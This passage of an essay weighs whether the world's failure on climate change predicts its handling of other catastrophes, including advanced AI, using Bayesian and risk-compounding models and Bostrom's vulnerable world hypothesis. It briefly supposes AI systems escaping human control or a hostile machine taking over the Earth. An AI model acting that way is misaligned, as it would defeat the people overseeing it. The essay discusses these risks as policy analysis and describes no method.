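In 2013, a year before he applied Victor's remark to human survival, Muehlhauser asked Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the future invention of AGI. They picked six features of AGI that a past case should share to be informative. MIRI's published summary discusses climate change only under the last two features, so the first four climate entries below are based on the history of climate policy.

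| Feature of AGI | Climate change | 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| May become a major threat at an unpredictable time | Mostly not, since warming is gradual | Yes, though financial crises recur |
| The world has little experience of it | Yes, at first | Partly, since it was new in scale but not in kind |
| May need difficult global coordination | Yes | National coordination, but among many parties |
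| May need much careful work in advance | Yes | Unclear |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | No | Partly, to protect their reputations |
| Failure would be a global disaster | On a much smaller scale, except in unlikely extremes | On a smaller scale, but the closest of the cases |

Climate change lacks the last two features. Most of the harm will fall on poor people in poor countries, and Sinick put the typical loss for the poorest at about 20 per cent of GDP a year. The study also cites an estimate by the economist Indur Goklany that warming would account for only 13 per cent of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather up to 2085. Given such figures, a minister in a rich country could reasonably expect to be fine. Muehlhauser and Sinick concluded that the response to climate change gives little insight into how policy-makers would treat a danger that could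 kill them too.

This argument doesn't depend on whether warming really is that mild, because a leader's incentives depend on what the leader expects. Kemp and others think the worst outcomes deserve far more attention. But expectations also shape leaders' incentives on AI, which weakens the contrast with climate change. A leader who thinks advanced AI will probably turn out well has no more personal reason to act than one who thinks warming will mostly hurt foreigners. Sinick wrote that people who think the risk is large may act because they would otherwise die, but people who think it is small may agree that somebody should deal with it and leave it to somebody else.

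The 2008 financial crisis worried Sinick more. He relied on a history by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who blames heavy borrowing, weak regulation, reckless mortgage lending, poor work by rating agencies, and bonuses that rewarded gambling. The crash hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, yet those in power failed to foresee and prevent it. Officials such as Larry Summers ignored warnings about excessive borrowing from Brooksley Born, who headed an American financial regulator. Some risks went unattended because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick thought that overconfidence and gaps in responsibility could also spoil the response to AGI, and called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will manage it well. A reader of the study saw another similarity to AGI in that people were making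 a lot of money before the crash and didn't want it to end.

Policy-makers failed at different stages in the two cases, so the financial crash is evidence mainly about whether they notice a danger, while climate change is evidence about whether they act once warned. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) recounts that when Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody saw the crash coming, members of the British Academy sent her a letter blaming "a failure of the collective imagination". Scientists had described climate change to governments by 1979. Dealing with a new danger requires both noticing it and acting on it. If the world notices seven dangers in ten and deals with half of those it notices, it deals with 35 per cent of all dangers.

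Muehlhauser and Sinick also quickly ruled out a comparison with geomagnetic storms, the bursts of solar activity that can damage power grids, because estimates of the average loss ran from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the higher figure comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with the $13 trillion or so that the financial crisis cost Americans. But Noy and Uher cite an estimate that a severe storm, of a kind likely to strike at least once a century, could cost the world up to $3.4 trillion in its first year, though other researchers they cite expect only short power cuts. Averaged over a century, $3.4 trillion is $34 billion a year, close to the top of Sinick's range. A planner who selects cases by average loss will therefore leave out some relevant ones, because a danger with a modest annual average can still do enormous damage in the year it happens.

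The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may be a better comparison than warming or the crash, because the leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid nuclear war. Sinick listed many poor decisions they made, and thought that even a 1 per cent chance of all-out war would count against trusting leaders with AGI. But the crisis ended without a war, so it is also an example of leaders pulling back once they could see the danger.

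The study is weak evidence for any of this. Muehlhauser and Sinick described their investigations as shallow, said they could not draw confident conclusions from so few cases, and based their view of the financial crisis on one book. They also did not test whether the six features separate past successes from past failures. Their most useful point is that the behavior of leaders who expect to be spared is a poor guide to how leaders would act if they expected to die.

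### Dangers without a practice run

Savulescu and Persson's herdsmen face what economists call the tragedy of the commons. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener 2016) describes a different problem, in which people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes. Societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons if they learn from experience to act together, but they can't learn that way from a catastrophe that has never happened or one that leaves no survivors.

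Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, had first used the phrase when comparing two books about disaster. In *Collapse*, the biologist Jared Diamond described societies that ruined themselves by using up their forests and soil. Wiener replied that people can usually see scarcity coming, as timber gets more expensive and catches get smaller, and that they often respond with prices, rules and penalties. Diamond had chosen mostly societies that collapsed, so his cases could not show how those societies differed from the ones that coped. The judge Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* dealt with asteroids, engineered germs and abrupt climate change, which Wiener found more worrying because they might strike without warning and leave no time to adapt.

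Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect such dangers. The first, unavailability, is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to overlook a danger with no examples. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, write that the same habit can lead people to take too many precautions after a recent disaster and too few when there hasn't been one.

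The second reason is mass numbing, which means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) describes people as unable to scale up what they feel for one person to millions or billions. In *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, Wiener and Hamilton (2025) give the example of Apollo 11 in 1969, when NASA planned to quarantine the astronauts in case they brought back harmful microbes from the Moon. The capsule came down in rough seas and was heating up, so the recovery team opened the hatch to get the men out, which let the capsule's air escape. Wiener and Hamilton think the team put three celebrated people ahead of a tiny risk to everyone else. That may have been the right decision if the chance of dangerous Moon microbes was low enough, but it left a recovery team at sea to decide on a risk to the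 whole planet.

The third reason, underdeterrence, concerns people who create dangers. A company usually has to consider that a court could make it pay for harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The risk costs the world $10 billion on average but the company only $1 million, so a selfish company would spend no more than $1 million to eliminate it. If the catastrophe would also destroy the courts and the insurers, the threat of punishment is even weaker.

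Other research complicates the claim that people neglect rare catastrophes. According to *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, people react more strongly to an event that kills 100 people at once than to one that kills 10 a year for ten years. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose. If sudden deaths frighten people more than gradual ones, governments might respond better to a pandemic than to warming. Wiener acknowledged in a 2005 review that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks.

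But the Americans who stopped flying had just watched planes hit buildings. The review *High impact low probability events* finds that people often prepare too little before such an event and overestimate the risk of similar ones afterwards. Homeowners on flood plains, for instance, often go without insurance. This fits Wiener's argument, because dread seems to need an example. Dread would help protect humanity against a second catastrophe of the same kind, provided people survived the first.

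Asteroids are a better counterexample. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, and officials once laughed at the subject, yet governments now pay to track asteroids and have practised deflecting one. In *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, Seth Baum and colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute take this as evidence that policy-makers can learn to take even such a danger seriously. Persuading them also took little effort, since a small group of astronomers had to convince only one space agency.

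Governments have had many more chances to learn from climate change than they would have with Wiener's catastrophes. They have had yearly emissions figures, a public temperature record, and more than thirty conferences at which to correct their mistakes. If they still did badly, they may do worse in a catastrophe that gives them no such feedback. On this view, predictions based on the response to climate change would overestimate how well the world would handle an engineered pandemic.

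The climate record predicts the response to other catastrophes only if governments fail at both for related reasons. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* links the neglect of new kinds of catastrophe to the lack of memorable examples, but links inaction on climate change to other habits, such as caring less about later harm and self-serving reasoning about how bad it will be. Those habits might not affect the response to a danger that is close and obviously lethal. Wiener's three mechanisms are plausible, and each has some supporting evidence, but nobody has measured how much worse societies handle kinds of catastrophe they haven't experienced.

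### How much should one failure change a forecast?

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a planner initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the world is capable of large, timely collective responses. A capable world might still fail on climate change, and an incapable one might succeed by luck. Imagine 200 possible worlds, 100 capable and 100 incapable.

If climate change is an extremely hard problem, perhaps 60 of the capable worlds would fail on it, along with 95 of the incapable ones. Capable worlds would then account for 60 of the 155 failures, so a planner who learns that our world failed should put the chance that it is capable at about 39 per cent. If climate change is a problem that a capable world would nearly always solve, only 10 of the capable worlds would fail, along with the same 95 incapable ones. Capable worlds would then account for 10 of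 the 105 failures, and the planner should put the chance at about 10 per cent.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

0.5 × 0.60 ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

0.5 × 0.10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

The two planners agree on what happened and how an incapable world would behave. They disagree only on how hard a problem climate change is, meaning how often a capable world would have failed to act in time.

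Successes are also evidence of whether the world is capable. Suppose a capable world would repair the ozone layer 95 per cent of the time and an incapable one 50 per cent of the time. For a planner who thinks the climate problem was hard, learning that the world succeeded raises the probability that it is capable from 39 per cent to about 55, slightly above where the planner began, so the two cases roughly cancel out. For a planner who thinks the climate problem was easy, the probability rises only from 10 per cent to about 17, and it would take several more successes like the ozone treaty to offset the climate failure.

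There are good grounds for calling climate change a hard problem, since in 1992 it had almost none of the features shared by other dangers that were dealt with successfully. The evidence against this is that governments had decades of warning, and some countries have cut their emissions substantially without becoming poor. The case for calling it hard still seems stronger because, as Victor objected, even the low estimates of the cost assumed that countries would cooperate. The sensible figure is therefore nearer 60 per cent than 10.

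If the world failed to act in time on climate change because the task was hard, we should expect it to fail at other tasks that are just as hard. The table extends the example to a new danger exactly as difficult as climate change.

| | Climate change is very hard | Climate change is fairly easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable world fails on it | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that an incapable world fails on it | 95% | 95% |
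| Belief that the world is capable, after the failure | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of dealing with a new danger just as difficult | 19% | 13% |

The bottom row adds the chance that the world is capable and succeeds to the chance that it is incapable and succeeds. In the first column, a capable world succeeds 40 per cent of the time and an incapable one 5 per cent, so the total is 0.39 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 0.19. Planners who disagreed sharply about the world's competence end up with similar forecasts, but they differ more about easier dangers. If a capable world would deal with an easier danger 90 per cent of the time and an incapable one 30 per cent, the first planner expects success 53 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent.

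The survival argument's third premise holds that survival planning needs responses as demanding as the one climate change called for. Where that is true, the long dispute over whether climate change is a special case hardly alters the forecast. The dispute matters a good deal for much easier precautions, such as stockpiling a vaccine, and the case that failure on climate change doesn't predict failure on these is fairly strong.

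The example also shows that Wiener's argument and the 2013 study are compatible. A capable world is more likely to fail on climate change if Muehlhauser and Sinick are right about incentives, and more likely to fail on the next danger if Wiener is right about experience. A planner could accept both arguments, think fairly well of humanity, and still expect it to mishandle a catastrophe it has never seen.

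The weakest assumption in using the climate record to predict responses to other catastrophes is that humanity has a single, general ability to respond. In 2020 a few countries produced vaccines very quickly and then failed to share them. Planners should probably estimate separately the ability to invent a remedy, to pay for it and to restrain a profitable industry. The climate record is evidence mainly about the last two.

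### Artificial intelligence as a case in progress

Most catastrophes on planners' lists have not begun, so nobody can observe the response to them. AI is an exception, and several writers on climate policy have written about it. A 2026 article in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" because the danger is global and could be irreversible, but might arrive within several years instead of decades. Wiener and the legal scholar Arden Rowell have also worked on the comparison, beginning with *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025).

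Baum and colleagues compare AI with four other dangers, each on a different point, instead of choosing one reference class. AI resembles biotechnology because it is a risky technology with many good uses, and nuclear weapons because great powers may race to acquire it. It resembles global warming because powerful corporations profit from the cause, and asteroids because the worst outcome is so severe. This is more sensible than asking whether AI as a whole is like climate change. But a forecaster with four comparisons can emphasise whichever one suits their preferred conclusion.

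AI looks harder than climate change to regulate in time because it changes faster. Thirteen years passed between the Charney report and the first climate treaty, and AI systems can change beyond recognition in two, so slow lawmaking does more damage. Wiener and Rowell (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, therefore recommend rules that regulators review and update on a schedule, along with scenario exercises that counter unavailability by helping officials picture extreme outcomes before any occur. They also want plans for coping with failures, since companies may find ways around the rules. But a politician who expects trouble from AI within a few years may still be in office when it comes, which provides the personal incentive to act that Muehlhauser and Sinick found missing from climate policy.

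Limiting AI would also require fewer parties to agree than limiting emissions does, which makes a deal easier to negotiate. Billions of people and every large economy burn fossil fuels, while a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. CFCs also had few producers, but DuPont could gain from a limit by selling substitutes, whereas an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. The Resources article argues that, without federal rules, no American company has an incentive to slow down.

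Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expected safety measures to be trivially cheap compared with the many trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That is plausible for testing and research, but much less so for slowing development, because investors have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on rapid progress and patients may be waiting for drugs that AI could help find. The essay also acknowledged that clean energy can be cheaper than fossil fuels, while safe AI may never be cheaper than unsafe AI.

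AI companies have behaved differently from oil companies in public. Second Thoughts counted it as an advantage that many people in the industry admit the danger, and the Resources article says AI companies have asked for years for the government to step in. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that twentieth-century industries defended themselves by casting doubt on evidence of harm, while the large AI companies do it by filling the debate with possible future risks. Both readings fit a company that warns of extinction in general but resists a particular rule. A better test is whether the company supports a binding rule that would cost it money. Its support matters because, as Baum and colleagues conclude from the older cases, success often depends on winning over the people who stand to lose.

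Experts agree much less about the risk from AI than they did about climate change. By 2001 scientists strongly agreed that people were warming the planet, and their claims can be checked against measured temperatures. No comparable measurement exists for the risk from AI, and specialists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost nothing to near certainty. Second Thoughts notes that nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system could escape human control. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, this kind of uncertainty about a threshold destroyed cooperation. Scientific agreement did not produce strong climate policy, but opponents of AI rules can point to real disagreement among experts, while oil companies had to manufacture it.

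Institutions working on the loss of control over AI are new and small. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts the handful of underfunded national institutes in this field with the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on climate. The gap has narrowed since August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI. The European Union also has a binding law, the AI Act, though it covers only systems offered or used in Europe.

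In the United States, pressure has come partly from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two months later, companies signed a White House accord with President Trump, and its commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter discusses the accord in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

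AI policy has produced panels and pledges much sooner after the first widespread alarm than climate policy did. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and rich countries accepted a voluntary aim for their emissions in 1992. These were the easy part of climate policy, however, and emissions went on rising for decades after both. AI companies could meet the deadlines they now face without delaying any product. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

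## What would a lasting failure to cooperate do to humanity's long-run chances?

If governments bring advanced AI under control, they will still have to deal with whatever people invent next. States that never get much better at acting together would face each new danger with the same weaknesses, and the risk could stay high for many centuries. Even if humanity would probably survive any one of these dangers, its chance of surviving ten or twenty of them would be much lower.

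### How the odds multiply

Per-century risk, r, is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. If r never changes, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. At Ord's estimate of one in six, that chance is 83 per cent for one century, 40 per cent for five and about 16 per cent for ten.

Ord's estimate is a judgement about this century only, and others have guessed higher. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, notes that the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by then.

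Nearly all of this risk comes from what people do. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a study that puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. So humanity could in principle escape most of the danger by changing its behaviour and reaching existential security, a state in which risk is low and stays low.

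How low the risk has to be depends on how long people want to last. At 0.1 per cent a century, humanity would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. To have a real chance of surviving indefinitely, humanity needs the risk to keep falling fast. If r starts at one in six and halves every century, humanity has about a 70 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If r instead falls to one in seven, then one in eight and so on, the chance of survival drops to 33 per cent after ten centuries and 5 per cent after a hundred, and keeps falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general condition that the risk added up over all future time must be finite.

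### What one safe century is worth

Thorstad uses a simple model, developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to ask how much good people do by making their own century safer. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk r is constant, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future, V, is then:

V = (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + …

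Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of not surviving is r in every century. Let V be the expected value of the whole future. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and again faces a future worth V, so V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r. The whole future is worth 5v if the risk is one in six per century, and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

If people remove all of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were, humanity is sure of v + V instead of V, a gain of v. The gain is the same whether r is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also makes whatever they save less likely to last long, and the two effects cancel out.

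Thorstad directs this argument at people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important. In this model, the first belief doesn't support the second. But v is the value of a century of life for all of humanity, which is substantial. Removing a one in six chance of extinction would save, on average, about 1.4 billion of the people now alive. Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the benefit to living people alone.

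In the model, lasting improvements are also worth more than temporary ones. Halving a one-in-six risk in this century alone adds 0.5v to the value of the future. Halving it in every century raises that value from 5v to 11v, a gain twelve times as large.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people could live in them, or people could live better. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, removing all of this century's risk adds v/r, where v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. This gain is 6v if the risk is one in six and 1,000v if it is 0.1 per cent. Growth therefore adds the most when the risk is already fairly low.

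### If the danger passes

Humanity's long-run chances are better if the high risk is temporary. People who expect this often call the present a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the table, r is one in six during the dangerous period and 0.1 per cent a century from then on.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Value of the future | Value of removing all of this century's risk |
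|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 83% | 833v | 167v |
| 5 centuries | 40% | 404v | 81v |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 166v | 33v |
| 20 centuries | 2.6% | 31v | 6v |
| It never ends | 0 | 5v | 1v |

The last column is always a fifth of the one before it, because removing the risk raises the chance of surviving this century from five-sixths to certainty.

A lasting failure of governance would move humanity down the table, lowering both its odds of survival and the value of anything one generation did to protect itself. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and should do almost anything to survive it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take today, so they may as well enjoy life.

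A pessimist should still care about governance, because shortening the dangerous period from ten centuries to one would add about 668v, twenty times as much as making the present century perfectly safe and leaving the other nine unchanged. On these figures, planners who expect a long dangerous period should put more effort into changes that would end it and less into getting through the next few decades.

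The safe level is also very demanding. Ord's figure for climate change alone, 1 in 1,000, would use up the entire 0.1 per cent.

### Will humanity grow wiser?

Thorstad doubts that a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one is likely. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and future technologies will presumably be more powerful still. Something would have to cut the risk by a factor of 167 to bring it from one in six down to 0.1 per cent.

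Sagan and Ord both blame the danger on a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. Thorstad objects that neither explains why we should expect humanity to become much wiser, or how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as unity and patience, even if individuals stay much as they are. A later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, examines both of these virtues.

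Unity would lead governments to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. A government responsible for a twentieth of the world's people would then have twenty times as many to protect, so Thorstad argues that its reasons to prevent extinction could grow at most twentyfold, far less than the pessimists' argument requires. But its efforts could grow by more than that, because behaviour need not change in proportion to reasons. In the ten-country game, if a country counted everyone's benefit, its return would rise only tenfold, from 0.3 to 3, but it would go from paying nothing to paying in full.

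Thorstad is harder to answer on whether such unity will come about. The examples given of growing unity are the United Nations and agreements on trade and climate, but after three decades of climate treaties, governments could not agree on a text in Antalya.

Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can help make governments more patient, but expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are. Most people in the 125-country survey said they would give 1 per cent of their income, which falls far short of large sacrifices for people who will live thousands of years from now.

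Settling other planets would protect humanity against an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile machine able to take over the Earth.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists the reasons. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war could feed themselves through the dark, cold years after it, and local manufacturing would let an economy regrow after a disaster. Well-designed AI could block dangerous AI and enforce treaties almost indefinitely. The list includes no estimate of how likely each development is. But a few inventors or countries could supply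 most of them, so even a world that remained bad at cooperating might get some. Thorstad's papers leave open whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

Humanity faced very little existential risk for almost all of its past, so the present is an exception, which also gives some support to the idea that risk could return to a low level. But the same history is equally consistent with a permanent rise to high risk.

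People who mostly agree with Thorstad may still have strong reason to reduce risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at one in six for ever. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 167v + 0.9 × v, or nearly 18v. With only a 1 per cent chance of the fall, it is still worth about 2.7v. A planner would have to be almost certain that risk will never fall to get back to Thorstad's low figure. The result also depends on how far risk falls. If it fell only to 1 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of the fall would make removing this century's risk worth just 2.6v.

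### Whether wealth buys safety

Economists have offered a reason to expect risk to fall even if people become no wiser. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that humanity may have become advanced enough to destroy itself before becoming rich enough to spend much on safety. A second car matters less to a family than the first did, and a family with a comfortable life has more to lose by dying. As a society grows richer, it should therefore give up more consumption for safety. Risk would first rise with technology and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

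In the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, A is the most that a society's technology would let it consume, and x is the share of that amount it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky processes or paying people to look out for new diseases. The risk in any period is:

risk = k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds to it, but restraint reduces the danger faster than technology raises it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, a society that consumes everything it can and faces a risk of 2 per cent would face a risk of 4 per cent if its technology doubled. If people then consumed only half of what they could, they would consume as much as before, and the risk would fall to 1 per cent. They would probably use some of the gain to consume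 more and some to be safer.

Stopping technological growth would not be safe in this kind of model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. Life might be less risky at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation again, and if they kept repeating that century, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

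Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for "sufficiently extreme policy failures", and the record on climate policy is directly relevant to that exception. Their model has a single planner who makes the best choice for everyone. Shulman objected to this assumption in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, as did Thorstad, who pointed out that countries would free-ride on safety. Thorstad also objected that risk came from consumption in the original model, while most pessimists blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model meets that second criticism because technology does drive risk in it, but it still has a single planner.

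Short-sightedness alone would not stop risk from eventually falling, because that result holds however little the planner cares about the future. Free-riding does more damage because it delays the fall. Suppose that the amount a country will pay for safety doubles every thirty years as it gets richer, but that each country receives only a tenth of the benefit of its own precautions. Each country would then be about a century late in reaching the level a world planner would choose, since a tenfold rise takes a little over three doublings. Risk would still fall eventually, but if it is one in six per century, a century's delay would reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival by a sixth.

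Economic growth could make obstruction worse, because it also enriches the industries that profit from a danger. The United States has reversed its climate policies despite its wealth.

There is also evidence on the other side. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in spending on alternative energy research could be the turn towards safety that the theory predicts. Growth in emissions has slowed, and several rich countries have cut theirs substantially. Thorstad accepts that the same economic pressure may prevent the most extreme warming, of 10 to 20°C, even though a great deal of harm will still occur. A planner who thought like Ord might tolerate some warming, since they would consider it a much smaller threat than engineered diseases and AI.

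On balance, the record supports the idea that richer societies want more safety, but it undermines the assumption that the world will pay for it in time. The growth model gives good reason to think the dangerous period could end, but it doesn't reliably predict when.

### Bostrom's urn

Some dangers might require far more cooperation than climate change does. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. No ball can be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

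Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly hurt them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

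One kind of black-ball technology would let almost anyone commit mass murder, and if one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people. In another kind, which Bostrom calls "worse global warming", a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and together they devastate civilisation without anyone intending to.

Bostrom gets to this case by changing a few facts about climate change that have favored humanity more by luck than by policy. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, people might face 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. The gases might have built up for decades without visible harm and then caused a sudden jump in temperature.

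The difficulty in limiting emissions is getting enough states to adopt the rules when each would rather leave the cost to others. Better policing inside each country would not solve this. Emissions take years to do their damage, so a state can find and punish polluters after they have emitted, and it hardly matters if a few get away. Bostrom concludes that only effective global governance could compel all states to adopt the rules.

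A worse climate would also have given states a stronger motive to act. Even a selfish country may pay to avoid a large enough expected loss, and the biggest emitters would surely expect such a loss from 15°C of warming. Bostrom considers a similar reply about nuclear weapons, which states have never eliminated even though both sides in the Cold War accepted that the danger was real. Perhaps states would have eliminated them if the risk had been greater, but he thinks this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A delayed jump in temperature would be particularly bad, because states might not have a strong motive to cut emissions until the gases had already built up.

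Bostrom also worries about timing. Negotiators need years to explain a problem, answer objections and settle the details, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The American exits from Kyoto and Paris are examples. The climate record is therefore good evidence that the world lacks dependable governance, which is one part of the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence about whether the urn contains a black ball.

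### A government nobody could remove

A world authority strong enough to overrule any state would be dangerous in itself. Bostrom admits that it would create a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, the authority could forbid experiments that might show people a better way to live, and no other country would be left to try them. Bostrom also thinks some black balls would require surveillance, which could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world so vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

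A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so it should be counted alongside extinction. Suppose a world government cut the total risk of other existential catastrophes from one in six to 2 per cent a century, but had a 2 per cent chance each century of becoming a permanent tyranny. Humanity would have a 67 per cent chance of avoiding both for ten centuries, compared with 16 per cent without the government. If the chance of tyranny were about 15 per cent a century, the whole benefit would disappear. Nobody knows how large either risk would be under such a government, and people who distrust power will estimate them very differently from people who fear war.

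Bostrom's argument calls only for the power to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unsettled. States could keep all other powers, so this is narrower than "world government" suggests. But he adds that, under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could also settle these disputes by force, which most other countries would regard as a disaster.

The ozone treaty included trade sanctions even though there was no world government to enforce them. But few problems are as easy to regulate as CFCs were, so the treaty is reassuring about only some of the dangers Bostrom has in mind.

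### How warming could raise other risks

Unchecked warming could also raise r directly, by making other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that it could set off wars, help diseases spread, and strain food, water and finance at the same time, so that they fail together. It could also leave survivors of a nuclear war unable to rebuild. They call this last danger a latent risk, because damage that a stable society could manage becomes dire when people are trying to recover from another disaster.

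The argument is best documented for food. According to research that Kemp and colleagues cite, the chance in any year of production losses above 10 per cent in four regions that grow most of the world's maize rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. A government that fears a shortage may ban food exports, which helps its own people but worsens the shortage for everyone else.

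Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a "global systems death spiral" in which such failures could feed one another. Warming damages the soil, insects and other living things that farming depends on. Poorer harvests lead to hunger, which leads to conflict and weak government. Weak governments stop protecting forests and fisheries, which damages nature further and starts the cycle again.

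Each link has some evidence behind it, but the chain as a whole is a hypothesis. Beard and colleagues admit that nobody has yet set out a clear and credible mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. Research on conflict gives mixed results. Extreme weather seems to affect violence more than long-term trends do, and to affect local violence more than wars between states.

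Nuclear war is the most important risk here, and researchers know least about how warming affects it. Beard and colleagues cite a study that found 60 past incidents with the potential to lead to a nuclear exchange, a little less than one a year. If governments have survived so far by defusing such incidents, warming could do harm by making them poorer, angrier and more distracted when the next one comes. Beard and colleagues knew of no rigorous assessment of how much warming adds to this risk.

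Past collapses are a limited guide to humanity's long-run chances. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) note that climate was rarely the only cause. They think this should worry people more, because it means a society can fail under changes it could have adapted to. They also criticize writers on collapse for tending to ignore the places that coped, such as sinking cities that built sea walls and stayed where they were.

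The sharpest criticism of *Climate Endgame* is of its emissions assumptions. Kemp and colleagues calculated that about 2 billion people could live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today, but they assumed very heavy coal use. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, call that future implausible. They prefer a scenario with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, a range that includes UNEP's projection for current policies. For that much warming, they cite losses of 2 to 15 per cent of global output in 2100, when most people would still be much richer than they are now. They also warn that predictions of doom can do harm, as when fear of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation.

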